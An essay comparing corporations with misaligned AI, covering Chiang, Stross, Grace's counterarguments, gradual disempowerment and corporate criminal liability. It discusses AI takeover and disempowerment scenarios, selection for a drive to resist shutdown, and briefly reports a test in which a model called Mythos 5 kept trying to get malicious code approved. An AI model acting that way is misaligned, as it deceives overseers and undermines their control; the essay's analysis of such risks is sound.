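Two science fiction writers popularised the comparison in the same month. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Ted Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human could without checking whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations operate the same way. Their staff are presumably capable of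 this kind of judgment, which he calls insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He drew his examples from technology companies. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Days later Stross told a congress of hackers in Leipzig that people had invented artificial intelligence sometime between 1553 and 1844, when Britain allowed anyone to register a company for a fee. He meant "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". The website Boing Boing shortened this to "slow AIs" in its report on the talk.

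Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. On his account, a company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer, and an implicit goal of bringing in the revenue it needs to stay in business. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. Stross conceded that real companies are less single-minded than the paperclip maximiser, because they also expand into new markets and indulge whoever is in charge.

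Stross's main evidence was the roughly 1.25 million people who die on the world's roads each year, which he called a side effect of the drive to sell cars. These deaths are not a very good example of a harmful goal. Drivers cause many of them, and Stross had to combine the carmakers with the oil, road-building and insurance industries to get something like a maximiser. That combination has no board or budget, so it is closer to a market than to a firm.

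### Markets and bureaucracies as monsters

In June 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi published an essay in The Economist about a popular internet drawing. It shows a language model as a shoggoth hiding behind a human mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters that rebel against their makers in a novel by H. P. Lovecraft. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a longer version of the essay, Farrell argues that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too. Each condenses more knowledge than one mind could hold into something people can use. Prices do this in the way Hayek described, and bureaucratic categories let an official deal with people without knowing each one's life story. *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, also counts corporations as shoggoths.

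Unlike Kuipers and Stross, Farrell denies that any of these systems, including language models, is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. He adopts Shalizi's earlier view that markets and bureaucracies have no human-like purpose, only "an implacable drive" to expand. The disagreement is partly verbal, because a drive that persists despite obstacles is a goal in the functional sense. But Farrell also treats markets and bureaucracies alike, even though a ministry has a head, a budget and a procedure for detecting missed targets, and a market has none of these. A good reason to deny that markets have goals may therefore not apply to ministries.

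In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman starts from Hobbes and argues that people have lived with powerful artificial agents, states and corporations, for several centuries. Part of his historical evidence is that a state still owes its debts after everyone who agreed to them has died, so the borrower can't simply be those people. He credits these agents with much of the wealth and security of modern life, and also with wars on a scale that was impossible before. He thinks much now depends on how states and corporations will combine with AI.

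DeLong (2025) extends the label "slow-AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat that neither these institutions nor current AI has anything we could reasonably call intentionality. This claim was easier to defend in 2023 than it is after the test in which Mythos 5 kept trying to get malicious code approved, since a list of prices does nothing like that.

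### How people split

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has described the different conclusions people draw once they agree that corporations resemble misaligned superintelligences. Some think corporations are a threat and need much tighter control. Others point out that corporations have helped make people far richer over the past two centuries, and conclude that if this is what misaligned superintelligence does, we needn't worry about AI. Still others think we control corporations well enough to learn something from them about controlling AI.

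Miles says that people divide mostly along political lines. This suggests that the comparison settles very little, because people's existing views of corporations determine what they conclude about AI. However, they could all accept one conclusion, because it doesn't depend on whether corporations do more good than harm.

### Harm without malice

Mishra writes in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* that corporations operate as they do "not out of malice or intent" but because their survival depends on it. More generally, a system can do great harm by pursuing a goal at other people's expense, even if it has no malice or feelings. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible.

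The American cigarette industry is a good case because lawsuits and leaks have made millions of pages of its internal documents public. In December 1953, soon after researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on mice gave them tumours, the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed on a joint response.

| Date | Document or event | Content |
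|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers | The companies call their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration" in their business |
| July 1963 | Memo by Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson | Nicotine is addictive, and selling it is the company's business |
| 1969 | Brown & Williamson memo on how to answer the health evidence | "Doubt is our product" |
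| April 1994 | Hearing in the US House of Representatives | The heads of seven companies testify that they do not believe nicotine is addictive |
| August 2006 | Judge Gladys Kessler's ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris* | The companies deceived the public for decades, with "a single-minded focus on their financial success" |

Assuming that the companies would protect their sales predicts their conduct well, even when their circumstances changed, while taking the 1954 advertisement as a statement of their goal predicts it badly. For example, Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. That year R. J. Reynolds began to sponsor the main championship of NASCAR, the American stock car racing body, and its Winston brand was soon on television again.

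The tobacco companies did not aim to harm smokers. A smoker who dies is a lost customer, and some companies tried to make less dangerous cigarettes. In 1988 Reynolds test-marketed Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it, and withdrew it within a year because smokers disliked it. Liggett, another manufacturer, had developed a cigarette that caused fewer tumours in mice, but never sold it. James Mold, who had worked on the project, testified in a 1988 trial that the company's lawyers feared it would imply that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous. A company that put health first would have sold the cigarette, but the goal of making money fits both Liggett's decision and Reynolds's.

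In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. The companies' deception can't have caused all of these deaths, since many people would have smoked anyway, but even a small share of them would be a catastrophe.

Tobacco executives did have feelings, and Kessler found that companies under their control had lied, but this doesn't show that they wished smokers harm. People can lie about cigarettes out of greed, loyalty or fear of a lawsuit. The feelings of particular individuals also can't explain why the industry defended the same business for so long, because the executives of 1953 had gone by 1994 and their successors were still defending it.

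But the reply is right that people with feelings did the work. The tobacco case shows that serious harm doesn't require malice, or any feeling in the company itself, though it doesn't show that such harm could occur if nobody involved felt anything. The chess program supports the further point needed for that conclusion, that a machine can keep working towards a goal without employees who want their wages.

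### Is the fear of AI really a fear of corporations?

Chiang concludes instead that we should worry less about superintelligence and more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He thinks the fears of AI are sincere but do not reflect a real threat. He rejects the idea that technology companies warn about AI to distract people from their own conduct, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who had an obvious motive to do so, was complacent about AI. In his view, billionaires imagine a machine that stops at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves, creating "a devil in their own image".

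Chiang needs more than the resemblance between corporations and the imagined machine to reach these conclusions. He also has to assume that the warnings come from people who learned to think this way in business, and that there is no good independent reason to believe them. To conclude that corporations should get the attention instead of AI, he must also assume that concern about one takes away from concern about the other.

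The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed the first two assumptions in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He points out that the worry began with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and that scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Even if the billionaires had started it, that wouldn't show it was false. Alexander parodies the reasoning by applying it to black holes, which do exist. In the parody, famous physicists imagine stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves draw money away from the humanities. He adds that a fusion power plant resembles a star because the same process drives both, and nobody thinks this makes fusion power impossible.

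Some of Alexander's commenters replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to examine it. Much of the essay reads that way, and its complaints about Uber and Facebook don't depend on any theory of what billionaires fear. But Chiang also says the threat from AI is not real, and Alexander is right that the comparison doesn't support that claim.

The comparison seems to undermine Chiang's original doubt that a machine could be brilliant at solving problems yet never question its goal. He describes corporations as behaving in a similar way. As Alexander notes, the people at Facebook know that offline friendships are valuable, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation full of people capable of insight can pursue a goal without using that insight, we can't count on a clever machine to reconsider its goal.

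Chiang also argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems. That would be a reason for doubt if nobody had explained why one form is more likely than another. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with corporations.

Chiang later told Ezra Klein, as quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. This claim is more plausible, and we can test it one fear at a time by imagining that a public body with no interest in profit owned all the AI systems. Fears about manipulative advertising, or about employers monitoring their staff to cut costs, would shrink. The fear that a system will pursue a goal nobody gave it would remain, because it concerns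 what training produces rather than what the owner wants.

The assumption that the two concerns compete also looks weak. Corporations build most of the leading AI systems, and Mishra thinks OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 with little regard for the consequences because it wanted to be first. If so, someone who fears AI has a reason to care about how corporations behave. A journalist or legislative committee with little time may still have to choose between the topics, but the choice should depend on how large each danger is and how much anyone can do about it.

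### Have societies managed so far?

Farrell argues that once we understand markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths, we can stop worrying about the Singularity, when machines are supposed to overtake us. He thinks it already happened, a century or two ago. He expects AI systems to rise up against us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have.

This is reassuring only if the past went tolerably well. There is a good case that it did, since people in countries with large corporations and strong states live much longer than their ancestors did. But some episodes were very bad. One campaign began in 1953, and no court made Kessler's finding about it until 2006. Stross argues that regulation often fails partly because of who the regulators hire. They need people who understand an industry, so they recruit from it, and the recruits may keep helping their former colleagues. The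 law is also slow. The European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, small files that track them, took effect in 2011, but Stross thinks it would have been useful in the mid-1990s.

The argument also works only if AI systems share whatever features made corporations manageable. Corporations depend on employees who can leak documents or refuse to cooperate, and they are often slow enough for courts to catch up. Stross dismisses the Singularity, but he expects the law to work even less well against AI that changes faster than people can legislate. Katja Grace and others have argued in detail about the separate question of whether AI systems are more capable than any corporation.

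Farrell could reply that AI systems will not rise up because they are not agents. The reassurance would then depend on that claim rather than on the history. But the claim wouldn't make AI systems safe, since markets ruined people without being agents. Farrell agrees, and says that the old systems are terrifying as well as indispensable.

The history also gives little support for leaving AI alone. Stross says that drivers in the 1930s could buy a car without turn signals or brakes on all four wheels, and that cars became safer largely because governments required it. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi likewise call for political coordination of the kind that earlier stages of industrialisation needed. Societies coped with such systems partly by listening to people who warned that they were dangerous, so past success is a poor reason to ignore warnings about AI.

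## Where does the comparison between corporations and advanced AI fail?

The history of corporations is a guide to AI only as far as the two are alike, and they differ in more than speed. Some differences would make an advanced AI system more dangerous than any company. Others leave today's AI systems less powerful than a company with the same aims.

### Work that people can share out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines a great many minds. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that people could not have at any speed. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, places corporations closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves that term for groups far more capable than any that exist.

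A company can design every part of a smartphone because it can divide the work into pieces small enough for one person. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Simple arithmetic shows why hiring more people doesn't make a company think faster. Suppose that designing an aircraft takes 5,000 years of work that engineers can share out, plus two years of decisions that have to follow one another. With n engineers, the design takes this many years:

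T = 2 + 5,000/n

A thousand engineers need seven years to develop an aircraft and 5,000 need three, but no number of engineers can do it in less than two. If 5,000 copies of a machine did the same thinking a hundred times faster, they would need about 11 days. Wind tunnel tests and test flights would still take as long as they do now, so the whole project would take longer than that.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, makes a similar point by comparing aircraft with board games. Boeing's best airliner is surely better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against tens of thousands of people,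 who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

A company did beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but it used a program, AlphaGo. The company's engineers could divide up the work of building AlphaGo, which then played alone.

Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would, and a share price may drop as soon as a board announces a foolish plan, because investors recognise the mistake. Nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgment into something reliably better than the best of them. Poor communication makes this harder. *The UFAI among us*, a post that treats corporations as a kind of AI, says that they send information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

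These limits make a company easier to oppose than a speed or quality superintelligence would be. A regulator thinks as fast as a board of directors and can usually follow the board's reasoning. Regulators would have neither advantage against a much faster or cleverer machine. However, Arbital compares real companies with an imaginary paperclip maximiser, so some of the differences it lists are true by definition, including that the machine wants to kill everyone who opposes it. The comparison doesn't establish whether real AI systems will have such abilities or aims.

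### Copying an expert

A company that wants a second engineer as brilliant as the one it depends on has to find someone similar, pay her and spend months explaining the work, whereas a developer with one capable model can run a thousand copies by paying for the computing power.

Copies might also work together better than employees do. Carl Shulman has examined this for emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular person's brain. New copies of a saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties, so its owners could test some copies in staged situations to learn how far to trust the others. Experience might later change the copies' values in different ways, so Shulman suggests that they could consent to deletion after a limited time.

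Copies with the same character can still have different aims. Jensen and Meckling's manager wanted a grander office for herself. Two copies of her would each want one for herself, and they would quarrel over the budget. Arbital's prediction that copies of a paperclip maximiser would cooperate perfectly makes sense because every copy would want the same paperclips, whichever copy made them. But if an AI system cares about its own survival or its own task, its copies could come into conflict as people in a company do.

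If copies of an AI system share a harmful aim, they are more dangerous than a company's staff, because no copy has a private reason to leak documents. But their similarity also helps developers, who can find a fault in one copy and correct it in all of them, whereas a company that finds one dishonest accountant learns little about the rest.

### Why corporations do not evolve

Since companies compete and weak ones fail, one might expect them to become steadily more efficient, and more ruthless, over the generations. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that they don't, because they do not reproduce accurately enough. He starts from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is:

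change in a trait's average = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is the number of successors something leaves, divided by the average number. The covariance is large when things with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

Suppose half of all firms maintain their machines carefully. Each careful firm leaves three successors and each careless firm leaves one, so their relative fitness is 1.5 and 0.5. If we count a careful firm as 1 and a careless one as 0, the covariance between carefulness and relative fitness is 0.25. The share of careful firms therefore rises from 50 to 75 percent in one generation.

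This calculation assumes that every successor copies its parent exactly. The table compares this result with a case where successors copy their parent's practice half the time and otherwise become careful or careless at random.

| Generation | Careful firms if copying is exact | Careful firms if copying works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 96% | 68% |
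| 4 | 99% | 68% |

With poor copying, careful firms never exceed about 68 percent, however long the competition lasts. Selection is just as strong, but each generation loses much of what the previous one gained.

Yudkowsky thinks real companies copy themselves badly. Much of a company's character comes from its leading people, and a company that spins off a division can't give it a copy of the chief executive. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. Accurate copying matters because, by his figures, a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it spread too. Even if companies copied themselves perfectly, he estimates, they would have had ten generations at most.

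He accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the sky. The stars we see tend to be long-lived, but that does not make new stars last longer. He attributes a company's complex features mainly to deliberate human design.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen reaches the same conclusion from the large, lasting differences in efficiency between companies. If the best company could clone itself, its descendants would have taken over one industry after another. But a division that leaves a successful company often lacks whatever made the parent successful. Branwen adds that a manager who made millions of decisions learns from bankruptcy only that the company failed, not which decisions were to blame.

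Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that companies can copy one another's ideas without reproducing. They can, and Alchian relied on such imitation in his account of how managers behave. But imitation is slow. Another reader answered that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. Many of the Indian textile owners also hadn't heard of practices that were standard elsewhere.

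Economists in the tradition of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter appear to disagree with Yudkowsky. As *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) explains, they treat the firm as the main carrier of lasting differences in ability and as what competition selects. Both views can be right, because a firm can keep its advantages for decades without being able to pass them on.

Software does not have this problem. Branwen points out that people can copy a program such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, as often as they like without any loss of skill, and can then improve it step by step, so AI systems are likely to improve faster than companies. It does not follow that they will evolve a drive to survive, a claim by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that Boudry and Friederich examine in *The Selfish Machine*. Yudkowsky's post helps explain why, since he notes that selection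 needs variation as well as inheritance, and perfect copying produces no variation.

For now, developers create most of the variation in AI systems and decide which versions to keep. If they discard models that resist being switched off, selection will work against a drive to survive. If customers choose agents only by how much they earn, selection could favor such a drive.

### Staff, owners and rivals

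People inside a company also limit what it does. A chief executive who breaks the law for the company may go to prison, while most of the gain goes to shareholders. Arbital gives the example of murdering a rival's chief executive, which might help the company but would put the people who arranged it at the greatest risk. Arbital also notes that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

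Every company also faces other companies, governments, customers and suppliers, all made up of people who think at the same speed as its own staff. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser might escape this balance by improving itself. If it were two months ahead of the next AI project and could use that time to redesign itself, its lead could become enormous. A company can't do this because it can't redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve how it makes decisions often produce more rules and paperwork.

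I think this difference in restraint matters more than the difference in speed. A machine that needed the consent of people who could refuse would have to wait for them, however fast it was. If it didn't need anyone's consent, it could do a great deal of harm even if it were slow.

Companies have powers that AI systems currently lack. They own property, sign contracts, hire lawyers and lobby governments, all under the protection of the law. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people gain power much more through their place in society than through individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might spend all day fetching water, while an average American today can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. An AI system that has no rights and whose earnings go to its owner can't buy a place in that society.

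Grace adds that employers may avoid AI systems because they can't check what the systems really aim at. She also warns against expecting too much from one clever machine. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make it quick. On these points, present AI systems are less dangerous than corporations. These limits weaken as people give AI systems bank accounts and authority to sign contracts, and they would not stop a system that could persuade or pay people to act for it.

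### Does the record of corporations count against the warnings?

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, also uses corporations to test the main argument that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. She states the argument roughly as follows.

1. AI systems that outperform the best humans will probably pursue goals.
2. Their goals will probably conflict badly with what people want, because good goals are hard to specify and hard to instil.
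3. Systems with such goals and such abilities will probably take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating power.

Grace then puts "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that people want. A company that seeks only revenue can do well for a while and then use its influence in ways that harm society. Corporations can also do things that no individual can. The argument would therefore imply that corporations will ruin the world. They have caused serious problems, but few people expect them to cause extinction, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

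She anticipates the reply that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over, and that they consist of people who can restrain them. She says that if this is why corporations do not take over, the argument about AI should include these reasons and show that they do not apply to AI.

This seems right about the loose version of the warning, in which any powerful system with slightly wrong goals leads to catastrophe, because corporations are a counterexample. But step 3 of the full argument is that the systems take power because they are far more intelligent than people. Grace's version makes the same claim about corporations, and I think the parallel fails there. Arbital's comparison suggests that corporations don't have such an advantage in strategy, where it would matter most. Corporations therefore don't refute the full argument, but anyone who makes it has to support the claim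 about intelligence with evidence about AI. Grace still considers the risk a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely one.

One reply to Grace is that she compared AI with the wrong organisations. If the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest risk, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them by accident. Some have seized nearly total power within their borders and killed millions of people. Companies may look harmless partly because governments forbid them to keep nuclear weapons.

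This reply corrects a bias in the comparison, since Grace judged corporations by how they behave under the supervision of something stronger. But it doesn't restore the original argument, because no government has ever ruled everyone or caused human extinction. The record of governments supports a warning of great harm better than one of total defeat.

Governments also consist of people. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a computer warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. A fully automatic system might have responded differently. Neither comparison can show how a powerful organisation would behave without such people in it.

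### Why institutions serve people at all

Grace observes that many people broadly favour corporations because corporate goals overlap with their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation for this overlap and argues that AI could remove its cause.

On this account, people keep institutions serving their interests through explicit controls, such as voting or refusing to buy a product, and through implicit ones, which exist because institutions can't function without people. A company needs staff who turn up and customers who have wages to spend. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even rulers who care nothing for them have reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

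If AI systems can do the work more cheaply than people, the implicit controls weaken. Each employer who replaces staff may be acting sensibly, but together they reduce the share of income that people earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states are often less responsive to their people. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

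The effects could then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could press for laws that suit them. A government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have reason to agree. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment through which people judged the result. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, even if no AI system ever set out to take control.

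The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital, so they would receive all the income if machines did all the work without wages. Even if AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. People with money would also decide which culture sold. The post therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate in a few hands, but sees little reason why heads of state and AI company leaders would lose control too, unless the AI systems were misaligned. These leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. The post guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

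A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the King's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. The example also helps the other side, however, because it shows that people tend to fight when their power is at stake. British kings lost power through open conflict rather than unnoticed drift. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed.

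Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes this criticism more broadly. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements and conflict. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done, so the largest disruption could come before the technology is ready. He calls such a break in social development a "social singularity".

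He is right that a society would be unlikely to become powerless without a struggle, but people need leverage to win one. A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff are away. If machines did the work, the employer would lose nothing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the source of people's influence, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while institutions still need human workers. That also weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that we can deal with the problem as it emerges.

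The weakest part of the case seems to be the claim that every human will lose power. Critics largely accept the more defensible claim that most people could lose much of their influence. That claim is enough to undermine the reassurance people draw from the history of corporations, because corporations needed people throughout that history.

### How far do companies still consist of people?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI agents are spreading quickly but that companies still depend on human staff. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In it, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. These are shares of organisations, so a company can count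 as scaling up agents even if people do nearly all its work.

A Boston Consulting Group survey of almost 12,000 workers had similar results, according to Inc. Russia. Thirty percent said agents were already part of how they work, more than twice as many as the year before. Over 60 percent thought agents might be able to do at least half of their current duties within three years.

Organisations try these systems more than they rely on them. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). Only a quarter said their organisation had put a significant share of its AI experiments into regular operation, and using AI for a whole process from start to finish was uncommon.

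Technology departments may change first. Business Today's *Why KPMG thinks future jobs will evolve in the age of AI* reports that the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 2,500 technology executives and projects that within two years digital assistants will make up 36 percent of core technology teams and permanent human staff about 43 percent.

IT-Online's *Leaders say they won’t replace human workers with AI* (2026) reports a survey by the training company Udacity in which 91 percent of leaders said they would not replace their teams with AI even if they could. Their ideal workforce was about 65 percent employees, 20 percent AI agents and 15 percent contractors. At the start of 2025 the mix had been 74 percent employees and 8 percent agents. Udacity sells courses for human workers, which is a reason for caution, and leaders may abandon their stated preference if a rival cuts costs by replacing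 its workers. Nearly two fifths of them did worry about competitors, but they feared falling behind firms that combine people with AI.

It is also unclear what "20 percent AI agents" measures, because AI systems are harder to count than employees. One system can run as a single copy in the morning and as a thousand in the afternoon.

Employees can restrain a company only where they can see what it is doing and are able to refuse, so their number matters less than their roles. A company could keep two thirds of its staff and still let software set every price, approve every loan and write the reports that directors read. If the software did something harmful, most of the employees would never see it. Another company could automate nearly everything but require a named person to approve each large payment, and that person could stop a fraud.

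### Goals without feelings

Speed, copying, inheritance and legal rights affect how much a system can achieve or how hard it is to stop, but not whether something without feelings can have a goal. A mining company pursues profit even if it makes decisions slowly, and a fast machine would not need feelings to pursue an aim quickly. The one difference that does bear on the question is that companies contain people, whose desires help to keep a company working towards its goals. The surveys suggest that few companies are close to doing without people.

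The differences limit what kind of goal the corporate precedent supports. Arbital calls a company's aims "pseudo-goals" because the company's staff have conflicting aims and will not do whatever it takes to achieve them. A company can still have a goal in the functional sense without taking every opportunity to pursue it. Grace makes the same distinction for machines by imagining a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. The robot would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy or try to get better at it.

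Companies seldom pursue a goal regardless of the consequences, as a paperclip maximiser would, so their example does not support the further claim that an AI system with a goal will do so. A warning that an AI system will behave that way needs evidence about that system.

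## Does saying that the system had a goal excuse the people behind it?

Some critics would object to saying that an AI system caused harm in pursuit of a goal, even if there were good evidence that it had, because they think this moves the blame from companies to their products. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a statement urging regulators to look at what AI companies do instead of at imaginary digital minds. There is some evidence that wording matters. Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found that describing a picture-making program as an agent instead of a tool changed how readers divided responsibility among the people involved.

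At least one company has tried to use its chatbot as an excuse. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

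People have long had a similar worry about companies. If the company did it, perhaps nobody who works there did.

### How a court finds intent in a company

Fraud is a crime only if someone acted with a particular state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. A company has no feelings of greed or guilt for a court to examine, so courts need rules about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

In American federal law, an employee's intent usually counts as the company's if the employee was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after an assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The rule doesn't require the court to determine what the company was aiming at. A railroad with a sincere policy against rebates could still be guilty if a manager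 paid one to win business. A company's legal intent can therefore differ from its goal in the functional sense.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, let a jury add together what different employees knew. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two or more cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury subpoena arrived in 1985.

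The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication. The appeals court replied that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all of it.

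The law punished only wilful failures to report, so knowledge alone was not enough to convict. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully if an employee had, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge this, jurors had to look at how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. That is close to working out a company's priorities from its behaviour. But there was also evidence against one individual, which makes the case a weaker example of pooled knowledge. A teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer".

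English courts were more reluctant to find companies guilty. The British government's *Factsheet* (2023) describes the identification doctrine as the test for treating a person's actions and mind as a company's. Under this doctrine, prosecutors usually had to show that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had charged full price for washing powder that it advertised at a discount. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. The doctrine made large companies harder to convict than small ones, since the directors of a large company rarely handle the details themselves.

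Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023 and for all other crimes in 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, since 29 June 2026 an organisation commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits one while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026 a significant expansion of corporate criminal liability* explains that a person's function, not their title, makes them a senior manager. Someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the business is likely to qualify.

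According to an article on Mondaq, prosecutors don't have to show that the organisation authorised or knew about the conduct, and they can still use the older doctrine instead. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) adds that good compliance procedures are no defence.

### Convicting the company and the employee

A company's guilt does not excuse its employees under any of these rules. In the railroad case, the jury convicted both the company and the assistant traffic manager. Under the new British rule, the company commits the offence because the manager did, so its guilt can hardly replace the manager's. In the Bank of New England case, the jury convicted the bank alone, but only because it considered the charges against the two head tellers separately and acquitted them.

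In practice, though, prosecutors may settle with a company and leave its staff alone. In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a criminal case over faulty ignition switches, which a compensation fund had linked to 124 deaths. Prosecutors charged no employees. The philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez cite such outcomes as a reason not to hold companies morally responsible at all. But these outcomes result from what prosecutors choose to do and can prove, and the law would have let them charge both the company and its employees.

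### The ferry and the responsibility gap

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and the company had dismissed requests for one.

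List takes the case from Pettit's work on corporate responsibility. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. The manslaughter prosecution collapsed in 1990 because the judge would not combine several people's faults, and prosecutors could not show that any one person senior enough to count as the company had been reckless. Parliament responded in 2007 by creating a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, based on how senior managers organised the company's activities.

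List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and adapts a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when all of the following are true:

- An entity that can act, but that we don't treat as responsible, does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

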